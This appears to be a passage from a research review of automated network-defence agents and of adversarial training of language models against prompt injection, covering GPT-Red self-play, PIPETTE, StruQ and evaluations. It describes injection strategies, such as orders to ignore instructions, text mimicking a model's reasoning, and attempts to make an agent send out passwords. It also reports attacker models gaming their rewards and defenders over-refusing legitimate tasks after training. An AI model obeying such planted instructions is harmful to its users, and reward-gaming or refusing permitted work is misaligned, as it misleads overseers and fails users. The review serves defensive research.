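The researchers list mishaps that their simulator could not have produced. Commands to switch off a machine sometimes failed because a queue was full, but the agent's records showed them as successful. An early version of the isolation command also cut the machine off from the monitoring system, so the agent could no longer see activity on it. The simulated employees could originally turn machines on, and they kept restarting the ones the agent had shut down.

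For several rounds Lore was barely working, and the researchers thought their agents were blocking it. They discovered the problem only when they compared the agents with a defender that did nothing. After that, they began each day with an undefended round to check that the attacks worked.

Two faults lasted throughout the evaluation. The machine Lore started from had mistakenly been left without monitoring software, so the defender could not see or disconnect it. Lore therefore always kept its foothold on the range, whereas a good defence in the simulator could shut the attacker out completely. The translation software also never reported attack steps that connected to other parts of the network. These faults make the results harder to interpret, though real networks also have forgotten machines and broken sensors.

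### Moving a policy between simulators

To defend networks other than the one it trained for, an agent must have a policy that still works when the network is described differently. Saika, Du and Piplai studied this problem in *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (2026), using agents that attack networks. They trained each agent in one simulator, CyberWheel, and ran it in others without further training.

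Simulators use different observations and actions even for the same situation. One may represent a machine with a few numbers and another with dozens. Saika and colleagues wrote a translator that expresses each simulator's observations and actions in terms of the kill chain, the usual sequence of stages in an attack, from finding machines to stealing data. They also added an encoder, a neural network that adjusts the translated observations so that a second network can't easily identify which simulator they came from.

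In a second simulator, NetSecGame, the agents had 25 steps to reach a target. The success rates were:

| Method | CyberWheel (training) | NetSecGame (after transfer) |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | not tested | 0.2% |
| No translation | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| Translator only | 99.1% | 47.4% |
| Translator and encoder | 60.5% | 45.2% |

After the move from CyberWheel to NetSecGame, the agent with the encoder kept about three quarters of its success rate, and the one with only the translator kept less than half. Both agents did about equally well in NetSecGame, though. The encoder made the drop smaller mainly by making the agent worse in CyberWheel. An organisation choosing a defence should therefore look at how well it works after the move rather than how much its performance drops.

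The encoder was much more useful in CyberBattleSim, a simulator that describes networks very differently. The agent with the encoder won all 20 episodes, while the agent with only the translator won none and did almost nothing. The translator put the observations into the right format, but the same number meant something different in the new simulator.

The evidence from emulation is weaker. Saika and colleagues compared how often the transferred agents and an agent built for an emulated network used each type of action. The transferred agents resembled the emulation agent somewhat more than the original agent did. But two agents can scan, exploit and steal in the same proportions while choosing different machines, and only one of them may succeed. The researchers left full tests on the emulated network to future work. They also studied attackers, who need to find only one way in, so the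 results may not apply to defenders, who have to deal with false alerts and angry users.

### Training directly on an emulated network

Developers could avoid much of the transfer problem by training agents without a simulator, but training would be very slow. At 30 seconds per step, two million steps on a single copy of the Swedish network would take about 694 days.

Du and Kiekintveld reduced the training time to three days. Their agent, FOE-Dreamer, practises on eight parallel copies of an emulated eight-machine network, where each step takes five seconds. The copies can supply at most about 415,000 steps in three days, and resets reduce that number further. Because this is too few, FOE-Dreamer learns a predictive model of the network, called a world model, and does most of its practice inside it. The agent therefore still trains in a simulation, but it builds that simulation from the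 network's behaviour and keeps correcting it.

The world model separates the effects of the agent's own actions from the effects of ordinary users' actions. Without this separation, if an administrator's login triggers an alert just as the agent isolates a machine, the agent may conclude that isolating machines causes alerts. Another component predicts what the attacker will do next. During training, it receives the attacker's true actions as the correct answers, which are available in the testbed but not in a real attack. Once trained, it has to rely on what the defender can see.

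The network runs real services with known vulnerabilities, and software imitates the users. One scripted attacker, called Avoidant, withdraws at the first sign of a decoy. The other, Enticed, takes more risks when a target looks valuable. The defender can isolate or reboot machines, increase monitoring, plant decoys or wait. These are the average losses per eight-minute episode, with lower numbers being better:

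| Defender | Avoidant | Enticed |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | 48 | 38 |
| FOE-Dreamer without the separation or attacker prediction | 78 | 58 |
| Rainbow, a standard learning method | 102 | 76 |
| IQN, another standard method | 118 | 84 |
| Hand-written expert rule | 138 | 88 |
| Does nothing | 178 | 285 |

Rainbow and IQN had the same training time as FOE-Dreamer but no information about the attacker's true actions, so the comparison favours FOE-Dreamer. This advantage can't explain the whole difference, because the simplified version of FOE-Dreamer, which also lacked attacker prediction, still did better than both. The world model itself seems to make good use of limited experience.

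Doing nothing was the worst option in this test, although it scored best among the automated options against the guided attacker in the Swedish test. The two tests use different attackers and penalise intrusions and disruption differently, so a claim that an agent is "better than doing nothing" means little without the cost function.

Training on the emulated network also exposed the agent to delays that simulators often leave out. Isolating a machine took less than a second, while rebooting one took between two and six seconds, and the agent learned to prefer isolation when the two were otherwise equally good. But while it was unsure which attacker it faced, it sometimes isolated and rebooted machines repeatedly, interrupting users for no benefit.

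FOE-Dreamer was tested against the same two attackers it trained against, Avoidant and Enticed, so these results do not measure transfer to a new attack. Du and Kiekintveld acknowledge that they have not demonstrated transfer to unseen or adaptive attackers. Training directly on an emulated network removes the move from simulator to emulation, but it doesn't solve the problem of singleton testing.

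### Language models as incident responders

A language model can read logs from a network it has never seen and propose commands that developers did not list in advance, so it avoids some of the restrictions of agents with fixed observations and actions. However, it can also propose plausible commands that achieve nothing.

Hammar and colleagues tried to reduce that risk. They further trained a fairly small model, with 14 billion parameters, on 68,000 incidents paired with suitable responses. When a new incident occurs, the model suggests three actions, predicts how the recovery would continue after each, and chooses the one with the shortest predicted recovery. The recovery is complete when the attack is contained, its extent is known, the evidence is safe, the attacker is gone, the weakness is fixed and the services are running again.

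Choosing among several suggestions helps because at least one is likely to be useful. If each suggestion is useless with an independent probability h, the chance that all three are useless is h³. With h = 0.2, this is 0.8 per cent. But the model also has to recognise the useful one. Hammar and colleagues prove that it will do so if

δ > 2η‖J‖(‖J̃‖ + 1)

where δ is the smallest amount of time a useful action saves, η measures the error in the model's predictions on a scale from 0 to 2, and ‖J‖ and ‖J̃‖ are the longest true and predicted recovery times. Suppose both are 13 steps and a useful action saves at least one. The guarantee then requires η to be below 1/364, or about 0.003. Few models could predict the effects of an intrusion that accurately. In the experiment, the share of useless actions did fall as the model considered more suggestions, but more slowly than the ideal calculation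 predicts.

The test used logs from 25 incidents in four published collections, plus five false alarms. The trained model needed 13.46 steps on average to recover, compared with 16.21 for Gemini 2.5, the best of three leading models of the time. The average rose to 25.68 steps without the extra training and to 20.87 without the planning. The model also performed about as well as PPO on CAGE-2 and on another simulated intrusion, although PPO, unlike the language model, had trained for 10 to 20 minutes on each.

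This is better evidence of flexibility than a singleton test, but the "recovery time" is a count of actions in which unnecessary ones count double. Nobody timed the responses or carried them out on the affected systems. The test compares the model's plans with written answers, so, as in a tabletop exercise, a plan can get full marks even if it relies on a backup that doesn't exist. Hammar and colleagues recommend that people check most of the model's actions before carrying them out.

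Gao, Li and Hammar (2026), in *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, went further by running the commands in a digital twin, a copy of the affected network on which the agent can try a command before using it. A planning program decides which machine to recover first, a 14-billion-parameter model proposes the commands, and the twin shows whether they work. The experiment used a twin with five servers and three kinds of attack, including one that exploited weak passwords.

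The system recovered the network in about 90 per cent of runs. Four newer general-purpose models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did so in less than 75 per cent. The method from Hammar and colleagues' earlier paper recovered it in 50 to 65 per cent, although it had failed in only 3 per cent of cases in a test that compared its plans with written answers. This drop suggests that writing a good plan is much easier than carrying one out, but it isn't a clean measure of transfer because the tasks differ.

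The 90 per cent figure may also be optimistic, because Gao and colleagues scored the system on the same twin that it used to check its commands. In a real incident, the twin would be a hurried copy of a damaged network, and a command that worked on the copy might fail on the original. The system was also less reliable at identifying less common attack methods. When it reported that an attacker was exploring the network, it was right only a third of the time.

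Their time measurements leave out planning, the language model's computation and the checks on the digital twin. A later paper, *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026), reports planning in minutes and execution in seconds, so the omitted steps may well take longer than the measured ones. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) describes an agent that recovers 23 per cent faster than other models, but says future tests should use more realistic times. A defender who needs to stop ransomware within minutes has to know how long the whole response takes, including the model's computation.

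### From emulated networks to production networks

None of the studies in this section let an agent act on a production network, the kind an organisation depends on for its daily work. The subtitle of the FOE-Dreamer paper refers to "operational networks", by which Du and Kiekintveld explain that they mean an emulation that runs real software, not networks with real attackers and real users.

On an emulated network, researchers can restore every machine from a saved copy after a bad decision. The simulated employees follow a script and don't complain about disruptions, and the penalty for shutting down payroll is a number set in advance. In a hospital, the harm from disconnecting a computer might depend on whether a nurse is using it to check a dose. Nyberg and colleagues consider their approach far from practical for a real organisation, mainly because it is so sensitive to false alerts.

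They also warn that automated defenders could give attackers something new to exploit. In the Swedish test, the guided attacker caused 2,883 points of damage when employees were present and nobody defended the network. With the same attacker and employees present, the agent trained without noise caused 11,770 points of disruption by shutting down and isolating machines. An intruder who wanted to paralyse the organisation would hardly need to break into anything else, because setting off alerts would be enough to make the agent take machines offline.

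## How are language models trained on simulated attacks?

Unlike a network-defence agent, which sees alerts about an attack, a language model reads the attack itself, mixed in with the emails or web pages it needs for its work. Adversarial training teaches the model to ignore such attacks by having it practise on planted ones. How well this works depends heavily on where the planted attacks come from.

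### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that keep a model's errors small on average. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep them small when an opponent chooses the attack:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max_{a∈A} L(θ, x + a, y) ]

- θ stands for the model's weights, which the developer chooses.
- x is an ordinary task and y its correct result. Both come from D, the range of tasks the model will face, and E is the average over those tasks.
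- A is the set of attacks the opponent may use, a is one of them, and x + a is the task with that attack planted in it.
- L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's response gets worse.

For each task, the opponent picks the attack that causes the largest loss. The developer then picks the weights that minimize the average of these losses.

Suppose A contains three attacks, and the loss is the share of attempts in which the model obeys the attacker. One model never obeys the first two attacks but obeys the third 60 per cent of the time. Another obeys each attack 25 per cent of the time. The first model has the lower average loss, 20 per cent against 25, but the second does better under the formula, because an opponent free to choose would always use the third attack against the first model and succeed 60 per cent of the time.

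If the loss is close to zero, no attack in A can do much harm, but attacks outside A still might. If a developer defines A as text planted in emails, for example, a model with zero loss might still follow every instruction hidden in an image.

The formula has a long history in statistics, and developers of language models adopted it from research on image recognition, where a change too small for people to notice can make a network mistake one object for another. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let the attacker change every pixel by no more than a small fixed amount. They searched for the most damaging change by following the gradient, the direction in which small changes raise the loss fastest. For each of five images, they started the search from 100,000 random points and reached much the same loss every time, which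 suggests that they came close to the worst case. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best network still recognised more than 89 per cent of handwritten digits, but a network for small colour photographs got only 46 per cent right.

Prompt injections are harder to search for. An injection can be a sentence or a page long, so A has no natural boundary. An agent also alternates between writing text and using tools, and *PIPETTE* points out that the usual gradient methods don't directly apply to this mixture. In practice, developers use the worst attack they can find instead of the worst attack in A.

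### Templates, people and attacking models

The easiest way to get attacks is from a list of templates. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) used templates to teach models to follow the developer's instructions and ignore any in outside data. The system gives the model the instructions and the data in two separate parts, divided by special markers. A filter removes those markers from the data so that an attacker can't forge the boundary. The model then trains on ordinary examples and on examples where the data contains an extra instruction that the model must ignore.

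Hand-written attacks against the trained models succeeded less than 2 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues also tried two automated searches that were not used in training. In the first, a second model repeatedly rewrites the attack. This search succeeded 97 per cent of the time against an undefended Llama model, but only 9 per cent against the trained one. The second search uses the model's own gradients, and its success rate fell only from 97 per cent to 58 per cent. In terms of the formula, the training templates covered a small part of A, and the gradient search found attacks outside that part.

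SecAlign, a later method, also builds its training attacks from templates. For each input containing an attack, the developer supplies one response that serves the user and one that obeys the attacker, and training makes the first more likely relative to the second. StruQ trains the model only on the response that serves the user.

Human red teams find attacks that no template contains, but not enough of them for training. An existing language model can also be asked to write attacks. In tests by Wallace and colleagues, a model that revised its attack after each response from the defender succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts. But the attacking model's weights stay fixed, so it doesn't improve as the defender does.

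Developers can therefore train the attacker as well. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to attack using reinforcement learning. It earned 1 point for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one and −0.2 for output too garbled to extract an attack from. Its success rate rose from 34 per cent to 85 on the kinds of goal it had trained on, and only from 21 per cent to 29 on new kinds, though the two gains are hard to compare because they were scored differently. The target model stayed fixed, and they leave to future work whether such attacks would help to train a defender.

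### GPT-Red step by step

OpenAI's GPT-Red, the attacker that cut prices at the vending machine, learned by self-play. At every round, Wallace and colleagues run these steps:

1. The training system picks an ordinary task, such as listing the unpaid invoices in an inbox, and one of several defender models to do it.
2. It picks the one place the attacker may edit, such as the body of a single email. It also sets the attacker a goal, such as making the defender send a password to an outside address.
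3. The attacker writes drafts and tries them on the defender. It sees how the defender reacts, revises the text and submits a final version. The trial runs are then thrown away.
4. Programs and language models check that the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
5. The system places the final attack in the email, and the defender resumes its task from that point.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it reaches its goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and finishes the task.
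7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

OpenAI builds these exercises from tasks it already uses to teach its models browsing, office work and programming, so the attacks appear in the kinds of work the models will later do for users.

The attacker can't rewrite the user's request or change how the defender's tools work. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text of the email. Sometimes it also sees everything the defender did after reading a draft, including the probability of each word in its response. Few criminals would know that much about their target, but the extra information helps the attacker learn faster, which gives the defender more to practise on.

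### Why the defender must finish its task

A model can prevent harm by refusing a request for malware. In a prompt injection attack, however, the user's request is harmless, and the injected instructions appear alongside information the model needs.

*PIPETTE* therefore rewards the defender only if it both resists the attack and finishes the task:

r = u × (1 − v)

where u is 1 if the defender finished the user's task and 0 if it didn't, and v is 1 if it carried out the attacker's. A defender that refuses to read the inbox earns 0, the same as one that lists the invoices and also sends out the password. It earns 1 only by listing the invoices and ignoring the injection.

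This also means one side's loss isn't always the other's gain. If the defender ignores the injection but gives up on the invoices, neither side gets a reward. This can't happen in chess self-play, where one player loses only if the other wins.

### Why the attacker needs many opponents

In early experiments, Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against a single defender. The attacker often settled on a few similar tricks, a failure known as mode collapse. Reinforcement learning encourages this because it keeps rewarding a trick that already works, and new tricks usually fail at first.

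Suppose there are three defenders, each of which falls for a different trick. An attacker that always uses the first trick succeeds a third of the time. An attacker that tests a draft to work out which defender it faces, then uses the trick that defender falls for, can succeed nearly every time. With only one defender, the attacker would gain nothing by learning the other two tricks, so the defender would never practise against them.

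Wallace and colleagues checked this by training an attacker against nine fixed defenders. When they tried attacks that had beaten one defender on the other eight, some of the attacks failed, so the attacker had learned to fit its attacks to particular opponents. But attackers trained against fixed defenders did worse against unfamiliar ones than attackers whose opponents kept learning, even though they became good at beating the defenders they trained against.

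Self-play can also lead to a cycle in which the defender learns to resist a new trick but forgets how to resist an old one, and the attacker goes back to the old one, without either side getting better overall. To check for this, Wallace and colleagues tested saved versions of the attacker against saved versions of the defender from different stages of training. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender, which suggests that the attacker had kept its old skills.

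*CoER* (2026) guards against forgetting more directly by keeping past versions of the attacker and defender and using them as opponents alongside the current ones. Its attacker can also plant several injections during one task and adapt each to what the defender has just done, whereas GPT-Red can normally alter only a single tool response or set of files. After this stage, the same attackers challenge a group of teacher agents, and the defender learns to imitate only the teachers' runs that were both safe and complete.

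### Trained attackers against fixed ones

To test whether training the attacker is worth the effort, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three opponents: a fixed model that wrote attacks from instructions, a fixed model that could also test its drafts, and an attacker that learned alongside the defender. The defender trained against the third improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

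The tests may have favoured the third defender. Wallace and colleagues used six collections of attacks to measure resistance to direct injections, in which the attacker writes the user's message and tries to override the developer's rules. Four of the six came entirely from attackers that OpenAI had trained, and these attacks were probably more like the ones the third defender had trained against than the ones the other two had. The defender was also a small model, and the comparison didn't cover attacks hidden in emails or web pages. Even so, a defender that improves will soon learn little from an attacker that doesn't, because most of the attacks will already fail.

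Early in training, the attacker mostly wrote crude orders to ignore earlier instructions. Later it found more elaborate methods, such as planting text that looks like the defender's own reasoning, so that the defender treats the attacker's plan as its own. Attack templates would have included this method only if a developer had thought of it first.

### How the attacks reached GPT-5.6

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained through self-play against models up to and including GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6, the model OpenAI wanted to protect, did not take part. After this training, Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red write injections for simulated tasks and added them to the many ability and safety exercises used to train GPT-5.6.

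Wallace and colleagues ranked the injections in one set of these attacks by how often they worked. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. This makes the test more demanding, since the model can't pass by remembering the attacks, but it also means that GPT-5.6 didn't train on the most effective attacks in the set.

GPT-5.6 therefore trained against an attacker whose own training had ended. The comparison of fixed and trained attackers supports training both sides together, so it is only indirect evidence for the method OpenAI used on GPT-5.6. Something like self-play does take place between releases. Earlier versions of the attacker supplied attacks for previous models, beginning with GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3 (OpenAI's two accounts differ), and each new model can serve as an opponent for the next attacker.

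OpenAI doesn't release GPT-Red. A model that excels at hijacking other models would be useful to criminals. Training this skill in a separate model also keeps it out of the company's products.

### When more successful attacks teach less

*PIPETTE* tested whether the attacker with the highest success rate provides the best training for defenders, using two existing methods for training attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. The researchers collected every successful injection from each attacker and trained defenders on these collections, either by reinforcement learning or by imitation, in which the defender copies recorded correct actions. They then attacked each defender in three new ways on 40 tasks.

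The table gives the results, including those for PIPETTE's own attacker. The last two columns show the share of the 40 tasks on which the most successful of the three attacks worked.

| Defender and attacker | Training tasks broken | Attacks collected | Broken after reinforcement learning | Broken after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 33.4% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 68.8% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
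| Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE | 70.5% | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, RL-Hammer | 25.2% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-8B, PISmith | 27.3% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-8B, PIPETTE | 41.1% | 2,112 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith broke twice as many of Qwen's training tasks as RL-Hammer, yet after reinforcement learning, the defender trained against PISmith was much easier to break than the one trained against RL-Hammer. The more successful attacker produced the weaker defender in three of the four comparisons. But two of the comparisons differ by only one task (2.5 percentage points) and a third by two tasks. Only the gap between 27.5 and 47.5 per cent is large. The results show that a higher attack success rate doesn't guarantee better training, but they don't show that it usually makes training worse.

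Mode collapse is again the likely explanation. Both older methods reward variety, but they measure it by the attacks' wording. RL-Hammer's attacker learned to score well on that measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text while reusing the same trick. A defender can train on thousands of such attacks and learn to resist only that trick.

PIPETTE's attacker earns a bonus for new methods instead. A language model reads each successful injection and describes how it redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. From these descriptions, the system builds a dictionary of 32 basic strategies. One strategy is to pretend that the user's task is already finished, and another is to disguise the attacker's task as an item on a work list. A second language model then judges how fully the dictionary explains each new attack. The bonus is

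c = s × (1 − e)

where s is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and e runs from 0 (the dictionary explains nothing) to 1 (it explains everything). A successful attack that is 90 per cent familiar earns a bonus of 0.1, and one that is 20 per cent familiar earns 0.8. A failed attack earns no bonus however original it is, so the attacker can't collect one by writing nonsense. The system rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps and keeps the old entries, which stops the attacker from returning to an abandoned trick as if it were new.

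Defenders trained on PIPETTE's attacks were the hardest to break in all four settings. The variety of those attacks may not be the only reason, since PIPETTE also collected the most attacks. No one has compared the second model's judgements of novelty with people's judgements.

### Feedback on each word

PIPETTE also changes how the defender learns. The reward r = u × (1 − v) is a single number for a whole task, which may involve dozens of decisions. A defender that ignored the injection but stopped too early gets the same 0 as one that sent out the password, and the reward doesn't identify where either one went wrong.

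During training, however, the developer knows exactly where the injection is. PIPETTE uses this to score each token, the word or part of a word that the model writes in one step. It compares the probability that the model would write the token if told to ignore the injection with the probability if told to obey it. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. If a token has a probability of 0.6 when the model is told to ignore the injection and 0.1 when it is told to obey, the score is ln(0.6/0.1), or about 1.8, and training makes that token more likely. If the probabilities are swapped, the score is about −1.8.

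The defender also learns to check, in its reasoning before it acts, whether what it has just read contains instructions and whether each step it plans serves the user's request. A model and a judge program together provide practice and grading for these checks. Once deployed, the defender has no hints or judge.

The full system did well against attackers that had about 250 attempts at each task. On GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had already trained to rank instructions by their source, the stronger of two automated searches broke 92.5 per cent of the tasks before PIPETTE's training and 10 per cent afterwards. On Llama-8B, the search broke 12.5 per cent when the model was defended by a successor to SecAlign and 2.5 per cent when it was defended by PIPETTE. But both searches used a small attacking model and the same 40 tasks, so a stronger attacker might do considerably better.

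PIPETTE trains the attacker once, against the undefended model, and then trains the defender once. It therefore can't find a weakness that appears only after the defender has changed, though self-play might find one.

### Refusals and lost usefulness

A model trained on attacks can become too cautious. Many harmless emails contain instructions, such as a manager's request to move a meeting, and a model that stops whenever it reads one won't be much use as an assistant. Developers use the term over-refusal for cases where a model turns down legitimate requests.

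*PIPETTE* measured the damage on 97 tasks that contained no attack. The table shows the share of these tasks that each model completed before and after training on attacks from the two older methods.

| Defender and attacker | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 61.9% | 54.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 61.9% | 60.8% | 53.6% |
| Llama-8B, RL-Hammer | 40.2% | 29.9% | 15.5% |
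| Llama-8B, PISmith | 40.2% | 25.8% | 16.5% |

In the worst case, Llama-8B went from completing 39 tasks to completing 15. Imitation did more harm than reinforcement learning in every row. A defender that learns by imitation sees only correct actions, so nothing corrects it when it strays from them, for example by abandoning a task. Reinforcement learning scores the defender's own actions.

This makes the low attack success rates after imitation less impressive. An agent that completes 15 of 97 tasks often stops before it could do what the attacker wants. Comparisons of defences therefore need to include both the attack success rate and the task completion rate, just as a network-defence agent's score has to include the machines it shut down.

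After PIPETTE's full training, Qwen3-4B completed 63 of the 97 tasks, up from 60, and Llama-8B completed 40, up from 39. These gains are small enough to be due to chance, but neither model showed the usual loss. The token scores seem to have helped, since Qwen3-4B completed 59 tasks when trained without them.

Whether training makes a model less useful also depends on how developers measure usefulness. Chen and colleagues found little or no loss with StruQ, but they judged answers to single instructions. An agent has to complete a series of steps, and one unnecessary refusal can make the whole task fail. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 kept all its normal abilities and didn't start refusing legitimate requests by default. That would be an important result at this scale, but it comes from the company's own tests.

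### The cost in computing

Training an attacker takes far more computing than filling in templates. PIPETTE's attacker made six attempts at each of 12 tasks in each of 250 steps, or 18,000 attacks in all, and the defender responded to every one. Each GPT-Red attack takes more computing, because the attacker tries several drafts before it submits one, and the defender runs again for each draft. In total, GPT-Red used about as much computing as the reinforcement-learning stage of one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest safety training run anyone has documented.

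They don't give that amount in hours, but OpenAI has published a figure for a related job. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran an automated search for jailbreaks that work on many different requests. The search used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years. It tested the model's safeguards and was separate from GPT-Red's training, but it gives an idea of how much computing large-scale automated attacks take, which few universities or small companies could afford.

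### Attacks that win by cheating

An attacker that learns from rewards will exploit mistakes in how the developer awards them. If it can edit the wrong part of a simulation, it may reach its goal by changing something no real attacker could touch, such as the defender's search tool. The defender then practises against an attack that couldn't happen in practice. Wallace and colleagues use validity checks to prevent this. The checks also reject some attacks that are too long or don't match the expected format.

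In jailbreak training, an attacker can paste forbidden material into its own message and ask the defender to translate it. The reply will contain forbidden material, but only what the attacker already had. Wallace and colleagues reject such attacks, along with messages that no real user would plausibly write.

Padmakumar and colleagues saw more cheating when a single automatic detector decided whether an attack had worked. The attacker learned what set off the detector, and its attacks became simpler. The researchers found little cheating when a language model judged the results by criteria written for each goal. Rewarding variety sometimes produced a better attacker, but it also made training unstable, and some runs ended with a very poor one.

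Some invalid attacks get past the checks because the defender's rules are ambiguous. In one of OpenAI's exercises, the rules forbid unusual symbols, and a program counts any such character as a violation. The attacker learned to ask for a reply in Chinese. When the defender complies with this reasonable request, the program records a successful attack, and the next update makes the defender slightly less willing to write Chinese.

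## Does the training hold against attacks the model has never seen?

GPT-5.6 trained on attacks that GPT-Red wrote, so testing it on the same attacks would mainly measure its memory. OpenAI therefore kept some attacks, some tasks and one entire kind of work out of the training and used them only for testing. GPT-5.6 learned to resist many of these unfamiliar attacks. But OpenAI chose the tests, and its own program wrote most of the attacks. On a benchmark from outside the company, GPT-5.6 did almost no better than the previous model.

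### GPT-5.6 on unfamiliar attacks

Wallace and colleagues ran five tests with indirect injections, which an attacker plants in material the model reads. The table orders the tests roughly by how much they differ from the training. The first three share a single range that covers all their results.

| Test | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks | The attacks | Just over 50% to 89% |
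| Held-out datasets | Also the tasks and scenarios | Just over 50% to 89% |
| Agentic coding | Also the kind of work | Just over 50% to 89% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in a public competition's scenarios | The scenarios and attack goals | Over 96% of attempts |
| Attacks that people wrote in that competition | Also the attackers | All |

The stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks tests whether practice on weak attacks helps against strong ones. This is near transfer, because the attacker and the kinds of task were familiar. For the held-out datasets, OpenAI kept one collection of tasks from each type of work, such as web search, out of training, so GPT-5.6 had practised that type of work but not those tasks.

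In agentic coding, a model edits files and runs commands in a software project. GPT-5.6 had not been trained against injections in this kind of work, although GPT-Red had been trained to attack there. Of the first three tests, this one is closest to a customer using the model for something OpenAI didn't plan for.

GPT-5.6 resisted a larger share of attacks as training went on, even though it never saw the attacks in these tests, so it must have learned something more general than a list of tricks. Some of the gain may come from other skills it was learning at the same time, because Wallace and colleagues compare GPT-5.6 with older models and not with a copy trained without GPT-Red's attacks.

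Half of the attacks still worked, but they had all already succeeded against some model, so an ordinary attack would succeed less often. Mislabelled examples and ambiguous rules also make a perfect score impossible in some tests.

The other two tests use scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models in 41 scenarios. An attempt succeeded if the model carried out a harmful task without revealing this in its final answer to the user. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once.

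OpenAI built a copy of these scenarios and had GPT-Red write, test and revise new attacks on GPT-5.6. Fewer than 4 per cent of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded. GPT-5.6 did better here than on tests closer to its training, probably because those tests contain only attacks that had worked before, while this one also counts GPT-Red's failures.

OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of the scenarios, while people succeeded in 13 per cent. The 84 per cent can't be compared directly with the 4 per cent for GPT-5.6, because the first is a share of scenarios and the second is a share of attempts.

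GPT-5.6 also resisted every recorded attack from the human competitors. One attack was first graded as a success, but an inspector found that the grade was wrong. Of the five tests, only this one used attacks written by people. However, they wrote them for older models, and a recorded attack can't change when the model resists it. The result shows that GPT-5.6 is safe from people who copy those attacks, which is useful because copying takes little effort, but not how well the same people would do if they attacked GPT-5.6 directly.

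OpenAI saw even larger gains against direct injections, in which the attacker writes the user's message. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2 per cent of a set of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 per cent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 0.05 per cent for GPT-Red's direct attacks. It reports higher rates for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content, the kind that matter most for an assistant that reads other people's emails.

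### The limits of testing with GPT-Red

GPT-Red wrote the attacks used to train GPT-5.6 and most of the attacks used to test it. If GPT-Red never produces a certain kind of attack, GPT-5.6 isn't trained against it, and the tests may not reveal the weakness.

Wallace and colleagues name some areas where this could happen. GPT-Red has had less training with images, jailbreaks and attacks spread over several messages. They also warn that people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses, even though it outperforms people on shared scenarios.

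GPT-Red's advantage comes partly from testing its drafts. When GPT-5.5 wrote attacks without access to the defender, it did about as well as the human competitors. It did much better when it could try its drafts on the defender first, and GPT-Red did better still. A program that can easily test many drafts should be good at finding the best version of a familiar attack. Inventing a new kind of attack is a different skill, and these results provide little evidence about it.

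The tests are harder on the model than real life in one respect, because they leave out the additional safeguards around OpenAI's products. Real attackers should therefore succeed less often than GPT-Red did.

OpenAI used the same approach for its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of GPT-Red's indirect injections resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent, so these attacks succeed about one eighteenth as often. An attacker making a hundred independent attempts would still have a 19 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Some of the gain may reflect greater familiarity with GPT-Red's style, because Astra's training also relied on an automated attacker of this type.

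OpenAI took more care to include unfamiliar attacks when it tested Astra against jailbreaks. An attacker that had supplied no training data wrote half of the prompts in each fixed test. In another test, attackers held conversations with Astra and adapted to its answers. OpenAI describes these attackers as quite different from those used in training, and Astra resisted them better than earlier models did. This is stronger evidence of transfer than a higher score against GPT-Red, but the attackers still came from OpenAI's own exercises. A similar test with prompt injections would be more relevant to agents.

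### An outside benchmark gives a different answer

The Gray Swan benchmark described earlier also replays attacks that people wrote in a public competition. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
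| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, was hardly any safer than GPT-5.5 on this benchmark, although OpenAI's own tests showed a clear improvement. Anthropic published the comparison and competes with OpenAI, which is a reason for caution about the gap between the two companies. That rivalry is a less convincing explanation for why the two OpenAI models scored similarly.

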